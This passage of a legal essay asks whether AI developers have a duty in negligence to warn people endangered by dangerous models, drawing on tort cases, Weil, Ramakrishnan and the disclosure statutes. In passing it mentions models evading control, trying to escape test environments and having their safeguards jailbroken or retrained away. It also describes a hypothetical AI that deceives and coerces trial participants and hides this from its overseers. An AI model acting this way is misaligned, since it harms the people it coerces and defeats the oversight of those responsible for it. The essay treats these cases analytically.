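Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. Ramakrishnan reports that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to surpass every human in almost every field within the decade, but accepts that they may be too optimistic. He adds that some of the most severe risks, such as a model evading human control, are not yet well understood. Kierans and colleagues concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the politics of preventing it.

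This disagreement matters less for a warning than for more expensive precautions. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths on the first view and 10 on the second. At $10 million a life, that is $100 billion and $100 million. If a notice to hospitals and software firms would prevent 1 per cent of the loss, it would be worth $1 billion on the first view and $1 million on the second. If the notice costs $500,000, the developer should send it whichever expert is right. But if abandoning the model would cost $10 billion, only the first expert would recommend it.

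The example assumes that both experts have some evidence. If they were guessing, a court could treat the danger as far-fetched. A developer's test results are therefore more useful to a claimant than any general estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The results concern a particular model, and the developer can't claim that it never saw them.

### Models a developer can withdraw

Most frontier developers offer their models through a website or an interface for other companies' software, but don't release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Ramakrishnan explains that this lets the developer monitor requests, check users' identities, correct the model and cut people off. These safeguards are imperfect, because users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its training, but the developer can improve them after release.

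While such a model remains available, the risk continues and the developer can still reduce it, so reasonable care might require restricting or withdrawing the model as well as warning people. If a company discovers that its chatbot gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, issuing a press release while leaving the chatbot running would be a poor response. Once the developer has withdrawn the model, it may have nothing left to warn the general public about, although it should tell the authorities if somebody has already obtained the instructions.

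### Weights a developer cannot recall

Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, copy and modify the model. With a little technical skill, someone can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the original developer may not know. People who modify the model may also make it more dangerous by accident, because a legitimate improvement to its abilities can also make it more useful for causing harm (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

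Publishing a model's weights is close to the situation section 39 was written for. A developer may test a model carefully, publish it and learn a year later that a new technique brings out a dangerous ability. Ramakrishnan notes that the best ways to draw out a model's abilities may become clear only after release. The developer may have done nothing wrong, but its earlier act has left a danger that can last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

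The developer cannot recall a model that has been copied, because the file may be on thousands of computers. The leather-spray manufacturer in Germany, by contrast, could ask shops to return the cans. The developer could slow the model's spread by asking websites to stop offering it, but its main remaining option would be to warn people. It should first warn those who can protect others, such as the makers of software that the model can attack.

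Ball wrote in a 2025 article on private regulation that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, though he accepted that this could change. If he is right, a developer might not be careless in publishing the weights. But that would not excuse the developer for staying silent after learning that the model was more dangerous than it had thought, because section 39 also covers blameless conduct.

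Stolen weights also cannot be recalled, and only the developer and the thief may know of the theft. The argument for a warning is then particularly strong, because the people in danger cannot discover the risk for themselves. And if the developer never released the model, it can't argue that the public already knew what the model could do.

### What the public does not know

A failure to warn can be negligent only if the people in danger will be unaware of the risk. Developers can argue that everyone has already heard, partly from them, that AI may be dangerous. On this argument, a notice that AI could cause a catastrophe would be as unnecessary as the sign about the cricket match in Battersea Park.

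That is a good answer to a claim about AI in general, but not to one about a particular model. People who have heard of the danger don't know what a firm's latest tests found, whether a model has tried to escape its test environment, or what the firm is using internally. Ramakrishnan says that society relies on the developers to an extraordinary degree to understand the risks, because so much of the expertise and technology is inside those companies. The leading independent testers are often former employees of the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to test the models.

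People can also know about a danger without being able to avoid it. Yania could see the water and could have stayed on the bank, but nobody can choose to live somewhere a pandemic would not reach. General knowledge should excuse the developer's silence only if people can use it to avoid the danger.

### What an adequate warning would contain

Most people could do little with a notice about a catastrophic model, much like residents who live directly below a failing dam. But software companies can repair weaknesses, hospitals can prepare backups, public health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks, and governments can restrict the model. An adequate warning would have to tell these groups:

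- What the model did in tests, and whether its safeguards were on.
- Which people or systems that ability threatens.
- How confident the developer is, and what its tests could not settle.
- Whether the model is in public use, in use only inside the firm, or beyond the firm's control.
- What the recipients can do now, and whom to contact.

The developer would also have to correct the warning when it learned more. Some of this information should remain confidential for a time, because describing an unrepaired weakness in a widely used program would help attackers. In a few cases developers have let defenders use a model before the general public. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic first released a powerful recent model only to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure. Early access helps those organisations more than a general warning that the model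 is dangerous.

By this standard, existing statements discharge part of the duty. The public has learned from them that the danger exists and, in the cases of Fable 5 and Astra, that it comes mainly from cyber abilities. System cards add technical detail, but they normally accompany a release, so outsiders learn much less from them about models that stay inside the firm. They are also long and written for specialists. A hospital manager who read that Astra had reached the Critical level would not learn which of the hospital's systems to check.

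Disclosure also cannot make it reasonable to release a model that a careful developer would have withheld. A reader of *We Must Pace the Frontier* who agreed with Amodei still could not slow the industry down.

### Whether a duty can run to all of humanity

Cardozo's warning about liability to an indeterminate class, which a developer's lawyer would quote, fits this claim poorly. The class is all of humanity, which is large but definite, and the claim would be for death or injury, whereas Cardozo was writing about lost money.

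*Kuciemba*, the case about Covid carried home from work, gives the developer a better argument. The court feared that liability would disrupt essential services, and the developer can similarly argue that liability would keep useful models off the market. But the asbestos cases are a closer comparison, because a developer introduces its model, as an asbestos firm introduces asbestos.

A judge would probably also doubt that the duty was to warn. If a company's act endangers everyone on Earth, the usual response is to require care in the act itself. A claim to a warning is most realistic when it covers only the people who can do something about a known danger. The warning might then reach everyone else through them, as the asbestos suppliers in Delaware could reach workers' wives through the employer.

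### No injury and no survivors

A claimant would have no injury to sue over before a catastrophe, and afterwards there might be no claimant, no working court or no company able to pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. If so, the threat of damages gives developers too little reason to prevent these disasters.

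Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for a catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If a jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

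Weil admits that existing law would rarely allow this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times the actual loss. In his example the ratio would be 200 to 1. The jury's estimate of a 0.2 per cent chance would also be very hard to check. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier, before any accident has shown how the system fails.

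A more serious difficulty is that the scheme works only if somebody finds out about the smaller accident, and a developer facing $2 billion in extra damages would have a strong reason to conceal it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harmed someone and did not disclose the incident or take reasonable steps to discover it. That comes closer to enforcing a duty to warn, because the firm would pay more if it stayed silent than it would for the accident alone.

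Insurance could help meet the cost. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk that year in which Weil planned to propose compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous abilities. Trout favours a single insurer that would cover only catastrophic risks and ideally be owned by the developers it insures. One insurer for the whole industry could notice a pattern that no single firm would see. But an insurer can't pay for the end of the world, so its main value would be in what it made firms do beforehand.

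### Many contributors

One company may train a model, another may modify it, and a criminal may use it to cause a catastrophe. That need not prevent a claim if the harm can be traced to the model. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified copy to build a biological weapon.

Weil does not extend liability to harm that comes through competition. Suppose Chinese laboratories learn something from Meta's model and catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts people. Weil says nobody could hold Meta liable for that. He is surely right, and much of the concern about a race between developers is about this kind of harm. Warnings do not solve the problem, since each developer could truthfully warn the public about the race while continuing to take part in it.

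### Compelled speech

A duty to warn requires a company to speak, so a developer in the United States could object under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to include factual information about costs in his advertisements. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply the same lenient standard to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California required some clinics to display.

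A requirement to report that a model had broken into a test network would probably be closer to the Ohio rule, since it concerns a fact about the company's own model. A requirement to tell the public that AI may destroy humanity would be much harder to defend, because many people, including some AI researchers, dispute that claim. A duty in negligence is awkward here because a jury decides what the company should have said only after the harm has occurred, whereas a statute can list in advance the facts a company must disclose.

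### Courts, legislatures and private regulators

Developers can also argue that judges should leave such a large question to legislators. Ramakrishnan gives the strongest reason for doing so, although he argues for negligence over other kinds of tort liability. A firm that may have to pay for harm has a reason not to investigate its models or publish what it finds. If it expects one accident to bankrupt it, it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 he thought that detailed regulation might be premature. He now says that government or independent experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce these risks.

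Weil agrees that legislators should make the rules, but he wants them to strengthen liability. He argues that regulators could not list sufficient precautions, because they know less than firms do and nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe. Strict liability would give firms a reason to look for new precautions. Weil is persuasive about the limits of regulators' knowledge, but his approach seems unlikely to make a firm reveal what only it knows. Regulation is better suited to that, because an inspector can ask for test results before anyone is hurt.

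Kierans and colleagues think existing law gives developers some reason to follow voluntary safety standards, because a court may use them to decide what reasonable care requires. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tug's owner was careless in not providing a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one. On the same reasoning, a developer could not defend its silence just by showing that its competitors were silent too. They also describe how nuclear regulation in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge, and they want AI developers to document the problems they find and why they accepted particular risks.

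*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball includes telling the public about a model's risks and test results among the safeguards that such a system might encourage. This could produce better warnings than the threat of a lawsuit. But strangers injured by a customer would lose a claim against the developer under an agreement they never joined, and their protection would depend on how strict the private bodies were.

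Statutes already require developers to disclose some information about their models. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety frameworks and reports to the state. The EU AI Act makes developers give information to companies that build on their models and, for the most capable models, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. None of these laws requires a developer to contact the people its model endangers.

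They do not rule out a duty in negligence either. According to Ramakrishnan, SB 53's findings state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The American Law Institute has been preparing principles on civil liability for AI since October 2024, with Ramakrishnan among the participants. Courts that face the question may look to those principles.
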